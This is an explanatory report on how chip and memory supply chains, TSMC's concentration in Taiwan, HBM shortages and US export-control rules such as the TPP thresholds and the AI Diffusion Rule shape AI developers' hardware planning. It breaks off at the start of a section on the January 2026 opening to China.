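# Hardware supply chains and regulatory risk in the planning of AI development

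## What AI developers must buy, and which governments can stop the sale

A company that trains large AI models needs accelerators (chips built for AI computation), memory, buildings and electricity. A company that builds robots also needs motors, sensors and batteries. Few firms make the goods that are hardest to produce, and they are based in a handful of countries whose governments can forbid a sale, tax it, or require the seller to get a licence first.

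A developer's roadmap is its dated plan for which models or machines it will build, and with what hardware and money. Supply exposure is the harm to that plan if a needed part is late, scarce, more expensive or unavailable. Regulatory exposure is the harm if a government forbids, taxes or delays a needed transaction, or requires a licence for it. Both can apply to the same chip, but money reduces supply exposure much more than regulatory exposure. A buyer who fears a shortage can pay early to reserve capacity, but a deposit with a supplier doesn't secure an export licence.

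### From a chip design to a training run

Nvidia, the US company that supplies all the major cloud providers, designs its accelerators and writes their software but owns no chip factory. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as its foundries, which are factories that make chips designed by other companies. There is little choice of foundry for the most advanced chips, because TSMC makes about 90% of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

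The foundry produces a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The die works too fast for ordinary memory to keep up, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside it. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes a memory shortage caused by AI demand. Advanced packaging then joins the die and memory into one module. Nvidia relies on a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the finished products. Nvidia's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 linked processors. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure among the operators already receiving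 it.

Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before, when the memory is already available. Making an accelerator therefore takes roughly four months, but lead time, the time between ordering a part and being able to use it, can be much longer because it includes the wait for a slot in another company's factory. Nvidia reports that it has sometimes faced lead times of more than 12 months.

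The rack then goes into a data centre. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August 2026 because the company's fiscal years run ahead of the calendar, chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts that builders often have to secure land, power and the building shell two or three years ahead. He put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, at about $60 billion, of which about $40 billion could go to Nvidia. Inside, high-speed networks connect thousands of accelerators into a single computer. In a training run, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses that computer, rented or owned, for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside a single model.

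Nvidia has rivals at the first step, chip design. Google designs an accelerator called the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. But both accelerators also need advanced logic dies, HBM and CoWoS packaging, so a developer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on most of the same supply chain.

### The parts of a robot

A robot needs many parts besides a computer. An electric motor turns each joint. Permanent magnets inside the motor, usually containing the rare-earth metal neodymium, make it strong for its size. Motors work best spinning fast with little force, but a robot's elbow has to move slowly with a lot of force, so a compact gearbox called a reducer connects the two. Cameras supply images, and many robots add lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A lithium-ion battery powers the robot. An onboard chip runs the software that turns sensor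 data into movement, because a robot about to drop a box cannot wait for a reply from a distant data centre. Nvidia sells these chips too, and Amazon has agreed to use its Jetson modules in warehouse robots.

A developer with 80% of the accelerators it planned for can still train a smaller model, or take longer to train the same one, but a robot maker with 80% of its reducers can finish at most 80% of its robots, however many motors it has in stock. Server racks have some of the same problem, and Nvidia warns that one missing component can delay sales of a much larger product. The usual fear with accelerators is that the US government will block a sale to China. With robots, it is at least as likely that the Chinese government will withhold a part, or that the US government will block imports of the finished machine.

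### What governments can act on

The instruments are easiest to tell apart by what each one acts on.

| Instrument | What it acts on | Main bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | An item leaving the country, or who may use it afterwards | Bureau of Industry and Security (US); Ministry of Commerce (China) |
| Device restriction | Finished equipment or its components, because of their origin | Federal Communications Commission and Commerce Department (US) |
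| Tariff | The cost of an import | President and Congress (US); State Council's tariff commission (China) |
| Official purchasing ban | What the government itself may buy | Congress and the buying agencies (US) |

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send or transfer an item, or to let certain parties use it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a November 2026 rule that covers data centres renting significant computing power to companies with Chinese parents, so a licence can now be necessary even when the customer never receives a chip. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed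 this rule, so a planner who watched only BIS would have missed the offices behind it.

China's Ministry of Commerce runs the country's export controls. It has considerable power over the supply of robots because in April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare-earth metals and magnets that contain them.

Device restrictions, unlike export controls, apply where equipment enters a market. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American radio and telecommunications, and a drone or router generally needs its authorisation before anyone may sell it in the United States. The FCC can therefore keep a new model off the market by refusing authorisation, without using export law. Governments can also restrict their own purchases. In 2018, Congress barred federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei and several other Chinese firms. Such a ban doesn't apply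 to private buyers, but it can change what they are sold, because a manufacturer that wants government customers may find it cheaper to drop the banned part from every unit than to run two production lines.

Tariffs make a sale more expensive without banning it, and governments can combine them with the other instruments. In February 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia to send small amounts of an older accelerator, the H200, to named customers in China. The licence required the chips to be inspected in the United States first, so they had to be imported and incurred a 25% tariff, even though they were only passing through.

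Governments sometimes apply pressure without issuing a written rule. Nvidia reports that the Chinese government has discouraged customers from buying its data-centre products, including versions designed to comply with US export controls.

### Strategic variables

From here on, a strategic variable is a factor that the planner does not control alone, that other parties may change in response to events, and that affects which plan is best.

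A fixed cost fails the second condition because nobody is going to change it. The planner knows the figure and can budget for it. An ordinary risk such as bad weather is harder to budget for, but it also fails the second condition, because storms do not respond to anyone's plans. Past frequencies are a fair guide to future ones, and a planner can insure against the loss or keep a reserve.

Some invented numbers show why the second condition matters so much. Suppose an operator can build a data centre abroad for $8 billion or at home for $10 billion, and a refused licence would add $6 billion to the foreign project. If the chance of refusal is *p*, the foreign site has an expected cost of 8 + 6*p* billion dollars, which is less than 10 as long as *p* is below one third. This calculation is incomplete because *p*, unlike the chance of a flood, depends on officials who respond to what operators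 do. If many operators make the same calculation and build in the same country, that country starts to look like a route for diversion, the movement of controlled items to users who have no licence for them, and *p* rises. BIS gave diversion as its reason in November 2026 when it extended licence requirements to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

The definition is easiest to apply to a data centre's electricity rates when a contract fixes them for ten years. The total bill will vary with use, but the rates are settled, so they are a fixed cost for those ten years. They become strategic again when the contract nears its end, or earlier if the supplier or a regulator has the power to reopen it.

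An earthquake in Taiwan would involve both ordinary and strategic risk. So much of the supply chain runs through TSMC that an earthquake could change which plan is best, and Nvidia lists earthquakes among the events that could disrupt its manufacturing. The earthquake itself is an ordinary risk, though a very large one, because nobody decides to cause it. The strategic risk comes afterwards, when TSMC would have to choose whose wafers to make first on the machines that still worked. Nvidia separately lists the danger that a foundry will put other customers' orders ahead of Nvidia's.

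An export licence that may be traded away in diplomacy meets all three conditions, and Nvidia's H200 chip is the clearest example so far. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) gives the sequence of events. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. In October 2025 President Trump met President Xi in South Korea and said afterwards that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if a quarter of the proceeds went to the United States, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider licence applications case by case. Permission to sell the same chip changed as the two governments bargained, and either of them could still block the trade.

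Nvidia responded by planning as if its data-centre sales to China would be blocked. By its August 2026 call it had shipped some H200s there, worth less than 1% of that quarter's data-centre revenue, but it left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. It did the same in November. Any sale that goes through adds to the forecast revenue. This protects the forecast, but it doesn't address a problem Nvidia raises in its annual report, that its absence from China helps competitors build up their own customers.

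The third condition also means that whether the label applies depends on the planner. The H200 licence may not affect the plans of a developer that trains only in Texas and sells only to Americans.

### Four planners

A model developer decides which models to train, when, and how much computing to reserve for them. Its computing commitments can last for years. OpenAI has committed to Nvidia systems through 2030. Anthropic, according to the investment site inter.capital, has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years, while its contract with SpaceX runs to May 2029 and lets either side leave on 90 days' notice. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its income is much less firmly committed because customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's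 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

A chip designer decides what the next accelerator will be and how much foundry, memory and packaging capacity to book for it. Nvidia aims to complete a new data-centre system every year, and the largest part of its supply commitments falls within three years. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, quotes Nvidia's finance chief as saying these commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, mostly to buy memory. By November they had reached $390 billion. Such commitments lower supply exposure but can raise regulatory exposure, because Nvidia still owes its suppliers if a government stops the sale. This happened on a small scale in April 2025, when Washington imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a chip designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase obligations it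 no longer needed.

A data-centre operator, such as Amazon's cloud division AWS or the specialist CoreWeave, chooses sites, power contracts, hardware and tenants. It has to plan its sites over a much longer period than its hardware. AWS's latest order, for 2 million Nvidia processors, runs to about the middle of 2028, while Nvidia expects one campus intended for OpenAI to go through several generations of chips in 20 years. If a chip or a site breaks a rule, the operator can therefore replace the chip more easily than it can move the building.

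Shareholders in a listed company can sell their shares at any time, but a lender is committed until the loan is repaid, so lenders ask who will pay if a data centre's tenant does not. Some rely on a take-or-pay commitment, a contract under which the buyer owes payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Nvidia now gives such commitments on part of some data centres so that banks will finance the rest. Other lenders rely on a guarantee from a richer company. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a vehicle that bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

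One company can play several of these roles. Google designs chips, runs data centres and trains models. Nvidia has put nearly $50 billion into the AI laboratories that buy its chips, so if a rule cut one of them off from those chips, Nvidia would lose a customer and part of its investment.

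## Scarcity and concentration in the supply of AI chips

A part is scarce when its makers cannot deliver as much as buyers want at the time and price the buyers planned for. Concentration is the share of a part's supply that comes from one firm or place. Scarcity and concentration are easy to confuse because the best-known AI parts have both, but either can occur alone.

Data-centre sites with a working power connection are scarce, though many landowners, utilities and builders could supply one. Nvidia was the only seller of its H20 chip, but in the spring of 2025, after the new licence requirement, there were far more H20s than buyers.

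Scarcity raises prices and delays deliveries, and a buyer can respond by ordering earlier or paying more. Concentration can cost nothing for years, until a fire, an earthquake or a blockade removes most of the supply at once and there may be nothing to buy at any price. A second supplier or a stock of spare parts would help, but the buyer has to arrange them in advance, when they look like a waste of money.

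### The smallest input sets the total

A working accelerator needs logic dies, packaging, memory and a powered site. A surplus of one doesn't make up for a lack of another, so the number of accelerators a company can deploy in a year is the smallest of the numbers that the inputs allow:

*N* = min(*W*, *P*, *M*, *S*)

*W* is the number of accelerators that the wafer supply allows, *P* the number that packaging allows, *M* the number that memory allows, and *S* the number that powered sites allow. The supply figures in this table are invented, but the accelerator has the layout of Nvidia's Rubin chip, with two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

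| Input | Supply in one year | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2,000,000 (40,000 wafers with 50 good dies each) | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Packaging | 1,100,000 modules | 1 | 1,100,000 |
| Memory | 6,400,000 stacks | 8 | 800,000 |
| Powered sites | 1,800 megawatts | 2 kilowatts | 900,000 |

This company can deploy 800,000 accelerators, with 400,000 logic dies left over. More packaging capacity would not increase that number. With 25% more memory, the company would have enough memory for a million accelerators but power for only 900,000, so half of the extra memory would sit unused.

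The formula treats the accelerator's design as fixed, but designers can change it. Nvidia had planned to use 12-layer memory stacks in its next accelerator, Rubin Ultra. According to *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), from the market research firm TrendForce, it has been considering eight-layer stacks since the summer of 2026. In the example, 6.4 million 12-layer stacks contain 76.8 million memory dies. The same dies could equip 600,000 accelerators with 12-layer stacks and 300,000 with eight-layer stacks, if the memory maker could assemble the extra stacks. The company would then use all of its power, but a third of its accelerators would have a third less memory, and a large model would have to be spread over more of those accelerators.

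Nvidia seems to be making this trade-off. People in the memory industry told the investment bank Cantor in August that Nvidia preferred eight-layer stacks because they would let it keep shipping about 15 million processors, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *HBM4 헐값이라더니*.

### Why AI memory takes capacity from ordinary memory

Memory is the tightest input in the example because it was in the shortest supply for much of the industry in 2026. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. Its makers stack thin DRAM dies on top of a base die, which handles the signals to and from the processor. The same production lines make HBM and ordinary DRAM, as S&P Global (2026) explained in January, so a company that makes more of one makes less of the other.

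A wafer also yields far fewer bits as HBM than as ordinary DRAM, because HBM dies need room for the vertical connections between layers and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. TrendForce estimates in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) that HBM will take about 22% of the three big makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but provide only 9% of the bits. At those shares, a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields about 2.9 times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, puts the difference at three to four times. TrendForce expects HBM to take 30% of the wafers and provide 13% of the bits by the end of 2027.

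As memory makers shifted wafers to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), ordinary DRAM became scarce too. Contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast a further rise of about 270% in 2026. Together, the two increases would multiply the price by about six.

By 2026 ordinary memory had become more expensive per bit than HBM. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) gives a contract price of $48 for a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, a standard type of DRAM, in September 2026, up from $8.70 eleven months earlier. That is $3 per gigabit, when HBM averaged about $1.70. HBM prices had lagged because makers set them once a year, while ordinary DRAM prices change every quarter. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) describes Korean reports that SK Hynix had slowed the conversion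 of its lines to HBM4, the current generation, to make more ordinary DRAM. Accelerator companies therefore compete for wafers with laptop and phone makers, which is partly why HBM prices are expected to jump in 2027.

More HBM alone wouldn't solve the problem, because AI servers also use a great deal of ordinary memory. TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026) found in June that the main suppliers could meet only about 60% of Nvidia's need for low-power DRAM, which sits beside the general-purpose processor in its systems. Nvidia halved the amount of this memory in its Vera Rubin modules. AI agents also increase demand for DRAM, because they rely more on general-purpose processors to coordinate tasks, and each added processor needs its own memory. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes a shift from one such processor for every four accelerators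 towards one for each.

TrendForce expects the major cloud companies to raise their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027, with memory taking 47% of the total in the first year and 68% in the second. On those figures, spending on memory would more than double in 2027, while spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%. That is hard to reconcile with the size of Nvidia's orders, so the 68% may be too high. Still, TrendForce expects the combined supply of HBM and server DRAM, measured in bits, to grow by only 27% in 2027, so much of the extra money will go on higher prices.

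### When new capacity arrives

Buyers who have not yet secured HBM for 2027 will find little left. *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망* (권, 2026) reports that SK Hynix told investors in the autumn that it had agreed volumes and prices for the year with its main customers, and that Samsung described its supply as sold out. Micron has sold 75% of its 2027 supply, according to The Culled Criterion's *The AI Shortage That Could Become a Glut*, an AI-assisted article whose publisher had not checked the figure against Micron's filings. Herbst reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for both 2027 and 2028.

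Memory makers can add stacking equipment faster than they can build wafer factories, known as fabs. SK Hynix is ordering more equipment to join, cut and test HBM4 stacks and plans to run it in the first half of 2027, as 권 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*. But those machines need DRAM dies to work on, and the dies come from fabs. A company building a fab has to put up the cleanroom, install hundreds of machines and then raise the share of good chips to a profitable level. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School whom Herbst cites, expects the new memory fabs to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028. TrendForce is slightly more optimistic and expects some of them to add supply in the second half of 2027.

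### A crunch to 2030, or a glut

SK Hynix makes the longest forecast. In July 2026, on the day the company listed its shares on Nasdaq, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said the memory shortage would be worst in 2027 and last until 2030, as Roach (2026) reported in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*. A memory maker knows its customers' orders better than almost anyone, but it also gains when buyers fear a long shortage and sign multi-year agreements.

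Others expect relief sooner. Gerry Chen runs Team Group, a Taiwanese seller of memory modules, and profits from the shortage. Chen expects the worst of it to end in mid-2027 and supply to match demand in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. The market research firm IDC (2026) expected the imbalance to last beyond 2027 in key segments, but not indefinitely. The investment firm Bernstein predicts that ordinary DRAM prices will peak within 12 months and decline gently from 2028, but that HBM4 will roughly double in price in 2027.

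Some of these forecasts concern prices and others concern supply, so they conflict less than they seem to. Server DRAM that has risen sixfold in price could fall by half and still cost three times what it did in mid-2025. The forecasts do conflict for 2028 and after, and the industry's history supports the sceptics. Shih points out that memory booms have always ended when the new fabs opened, and Howell also raises the risk of overcapacity.

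The Culled Criterion describes how a glut could instead begin with the buyers. Lenders charge smaller data-centre operators more, so those operators postpone expansion and defer their orders for processors and memory. Companies that promised to buy parts for those orders are then left with excess stock. The article calls this chain hypothetical, and a small piece of evidence from late 2026 points against it. When some Chinese cloud companies cut their orders of server DRAM for 2027, North American companies quickly took the memory, which shows that funded buyers were still waiting. That demand would not have helped if the North American companies had been the ones to cut.

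Analysts have also been badly wrong over much shorter periods. In January 2026, S&P Global published consensus forecasts that Samsung's revenue per bit of ordinary DRAM would rise by 116% during the year and Micron's by 54%. By August, TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise by about 270%. The measures differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Also in August, Money Today's *HBM and foundry prices also rise* (2026) reported a forecast that average HBM prices would increase by 44% in 2027. In November, TrendForce put that increase at 122%.

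A planner can therefore treat tight memory supply in 2027 as close to certain, because almost everyone expects it and buyers have already signed for most of the supply. The evidence for a shortage in 2029 is mainly the claim of a company that sells memory. A buyer who signs an agreement now for 2029 could secure memory that would be unavailable any other way, or could have to pay far more than the market price.

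### Memory cost per accelerator

Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, cites the Korea Economic Daily as putting the price of a twelve-layer, 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack at about $600 in 2026 and perhaps $1,300 in 2027. The 2026 figure is fairly close to the mid-$500s that DIGITIMES reported from late-2025 industry estimates of SK Hynix's price to Nvidia.

The higher figure is less certain. Cantor heard in August that SK Hynix had set HBM4 prices of $32 per gigabyte for Nvidia and $40 for its rival AMD. In October an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities put some of SK Hynix's HBM4 at a little over $3 per gigabit, or about $24 per gigabyte, and Samsung's at $4 to nearly $5 per gigabit. 권 (2026) notes in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나* that neither company had confirmed these prices. For an accelerator with eight 36-gigabyte stacks, the prices imply the following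 memory costs.

| Price used | Per stack | Eight stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, Korea Economic Daily | $600 | $4,800 |
| 2027, low SK Hynix price in October | $864 | $6,912 |
| 2027, Nvidia's price according to Cantor | $1,152 | $9,216 |
| 2027, Korea Economic Daily | $1,300 | $10,400 |
| 2027, AMD's price according to Cantor | $1,440 | $11,520 |

At $1,300 a stack, memory adds $5,600 to the cost of each accelerator, or $5.6 billion for a million of them. At the lowest price in the table, it adds about $2,100 per accelerator. If Cantor's figures are right, Nvidia pays about $2,300 less than AMD for the same amount of memory, so a shortage can widen the largest buyer's lead.

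Hart ties the higher stack price to a 121% rise in HBM4 prices, but 121% is TrendForce's forecast for the average price of all HBM. Part of that increase comes from customers moving from the older HBM3E to the more expensive HBM4, so the percentage does not apply to any single product. Switching to eight-layer stacks would save some of the money, but less than a third, because each stack still needs its own base die.

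### Reserving supply years ahead

Buyers and makers of HBM usually agree volumes and prices for the following year in advance. Buyers who start early can get lower prices. In May 2025, Nvidia became the first customer to open talks with the three main makers about 2026 memory, and TrendForce (2025) reports that the early prices for HBM3E were well below those of 2025. By the third quarter of 2025, demand exceeded supply and the makers had the stronger bargaining position. Talks about 2027 began in the second quarter of 2026, stalled in June over the increases the makers wanted, and reached their final stage in October.

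More large buyers are now signing longer agreements with makers. These agreements assure the maker of future sales, which makes building a new fab less risky, and give the buyer a claim on output that may not exist yet. Some agreements signed since the second quarter of 2026 also include a price ceiling. Makers increasingly want buyers to back their commitments with money. Micron holds $32 billion in financial commitments from customers, according to unchecked figures from The Culled Criterion.

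Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments cover more than memory. They help explain why a smaller chip designer with a good product can still fail to build it in volume, since others have already reserved the memory and factory slots. Model developers such as Anthropic make similar reservations one step further down the supply chain, for finished computing capacity.

A contract doesn't guarantee full delivery. Chen says Team Group has contracts but can't get the full volume, so it buys the rest on the open market at 30% to 50% above the contract price. Team Group is a small customer, and a chipmaker that can't fill every order has less to lose by underdelivering to it than to Nvidia.

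A reservation can also fail because the buyer no longer needs what it reserved, as Nvidia found with the H20. The smallest-input rule makes this more likely. For example, a company that reserves memory for a million accelerators but gets power for only 700,000 still has to pay for all the memory.

### TSMC and Taiwan

Three companies make nearly all HBM. The research firm Counterpoint expects SK Hynix's share of shipments to fall from 47% in 2026 to 39% in 2027, while Samsung's rises from 32% to 40% and Micron's stays at about a fifth. This shift would make buyers less vulnerable to an accident at one company but not to a war in Korea, because SK Hynix and Samsung, both Korean, together hold 79% in both years.

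Production of the most advanced logic chips is much more concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of them. They are also scarce. TrendForce reports that TSMC's capacity for its 5-nanometre and finer processes is full, and TSMC has raised its 2026 prices for all of them. According to Hart, customers had also booked all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity until at least mid-2027.

Supplies of logic dies, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can fail together because TSMC is involved in all three. It makes the logic dies and does most of the advanced packaging. Since HBM4, it has also supplied the base dies for SK Hynix's memory stacks; SK Hynix used to make these dies itself. An earthquake or blockade that closed TSMC's Taiwanese plants would cut wafers, packaging and a large part of the memory supply at once, so contracts for all three would give a developer little protection.

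Epoch AI's production times give a rough idea of how soon a halt in chip production would affect buyers. If only the wafer plants stopped, shipments could continue for nearly four months while dies already made went through the remaining steps. If packaging stopped too, shipments would end after about two months. Accelerators already in data centres would keep running, so developers' computing power would stop growing but would not shrink.

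TSMC's plants abroad could replace only part of this. Its first Arizona factory began volume production at the end of 2024, and in October 2025 TSMC and Nvidia presented the first wafer made there for Blackwell, the accelerator generation before Rubin. The wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so in the formula Arizona added to *W* but not to *P*. TSMC included two packaging plants in the $165 billion Arizona programme it announced in March 2025, which would help more in an emergency than another wafer factory of the same cost. TSMC also introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first, so Arizona is better placed to keep an older accelerator in production than to make the latest one. TSMC's first factory in Japan, at Kumamoto, runs older processes that cannot make a competitive accelerator die.

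Samsung and Intel are the alternatives to TSMC, and the Eugene analyst says both are already getting orders that TSMC has no room for. Samsung makes the Groq 3 LPX, an Nvidia chip for running finished models, on its 4-nanometre process, and is building a factory in Taylor, Texas, where it will make Tesla's AI chips. But engineers design a chip for one foundry's process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the physical design and testing the result, which can easily take more than a year. A second foundry is therefore most useful to a company that already has a chip designed for its process.

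Published estimates of the cost of an interruption are large but dated. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a one-year halt at Taiwan's foundries would cost the world's electronics makers $490 billion in revenue. If the loss were permanent, replacing the capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion. Nvidia alone took in $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, so the $490 billion figure is almost certainly too low now. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, and the cost of a blockade at about half that. These figures include lost trade and financial shocks as well as missing chips. For a developer's roadmap, the three-year replacement time is more useful than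 the dollar totals, because it is longer than most hardware plans.

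## What US export rules on AI chips measure and forbid

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, but the United States can still decide who receives them. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad falls under US export law if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment, and all leading foundries depend on them. The rule's version for advanced computing chips applies worldwide, as Morrison Foerster points out.

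Whether a sale needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, and what the chip will be used for. BIS added these tests over four years, often after companies had found a lawful way around the earlier ones.

| Test | What matters | How it grew |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Computing power, and in some rules memory speed | October 2022, revised in 2023 |
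| Destination | The country where the chip will be | China in October 2022, then more countries in 2023 and 2026 |
| Parent company | The headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent | October 2023 |
| Use | What the chip will do, or whom it will serve | Supercomputers in October 2022, rented data centres in November 2026 |

Companies can export a chip below the performance thresholds almost anywhere. If a chip exceeds them, any of the other tests can trigger a licence requirement. Nvidia can sell an H200 to a German car maker without a licence, but needs one to sell it to the German branch of a Chinese car maker.

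Each licence requirement comes with a review policy that guides whether BIS grants the licence. Under a presumption of denial, BIS expects to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Under case-by-case review, BIS judges each application without presuming denial. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, even if the same sales still need a licence.

### Total processing performance

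BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP* = 2 × *MacTOPS* × *bit length*

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These operations make up most of the work in training or running a neural network. The factor of 2 in the formula counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Chip makers also count them separately in the speeds they advertise, so TPP is usually the advertised speed times the bit length, which is the number of bits in each number. Many chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives them the same score either way.

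In the official technical note, which the customs firm Gomsa (2026) reproduces, an example chip performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 300 × 16 = 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The note excludes the extra speed that some chips gain on "sparse" data, where they can skip many of the zeros. Nvidia's data sheet for the H200, for example, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. The speed without sparsity is half that, 1,979 trillion, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

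The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published specifications. The Rubin figures are the ones Nvidia gave at the chip's launch in January 2026.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second, without sparsity | Bit length | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Blackwell, in the GB200 system | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
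| Rubin | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 | 22,000 |

TPP does not include memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. A chip generating text has to read a large part of the model from memory for each new word, so bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 has 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth, so it is much closer to the H200 at running a finished model than at training a new one. A rule based on TPP alone would not account for this difference.

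### How the tests accumulated

The first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022), covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on essentially the same measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its standard accelerator, just met both conditions. Nvidia reduced the chip's connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its arithmetic speed the same, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It later made the H800 from the H100 in the same way.

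A year later BIS closed this route in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the connection test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. Weaker chips could also need a licence if they had a high performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from many small chips. BIS also extended the controls beyond China to countries including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and added the test of the buyer's parent company.

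Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below a threshold of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is below another threshold of 3.2. Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence until April 2025, when the government wrote to the company directly to require one. The new requirement, which planners could not have predicted from the published rules, covered chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, whatever their TPP.

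BIS had meanwhile moved further up the supply chain. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on HBM so that China could not import the memory for its own accelerators. In January, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made foundries and packaging companies check what they were making and for whom.

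The broadest rule came in the same week, at the end of the Biden administration. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and added a control on the weights (the numbers that training produces) of some advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the exceptions. Eighteen allies and partners could receive chips freely, approved operators could build data centres under a single authorisation, and most other countries could receive limited amounts. The rule limited many countries to a total of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s.

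BIS accidentally created a gap when it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule had moved the parent-company requirement for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, companies could argue that a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiaries no longer needed a licence. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the gap as lasting a year, with no clear count of the chips shipped through it.

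On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule, so it could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected little practical change because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

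On May 31, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a sale to a subsidiary still needed a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS reasoned that the requirement dated from November 2023, so the decision not to enforce a later rule had not removed it. "Bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had until further notice, but BIS did not define "bona fide", so an operator could not be sure that it qualified.

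### The January 2026 opening to China

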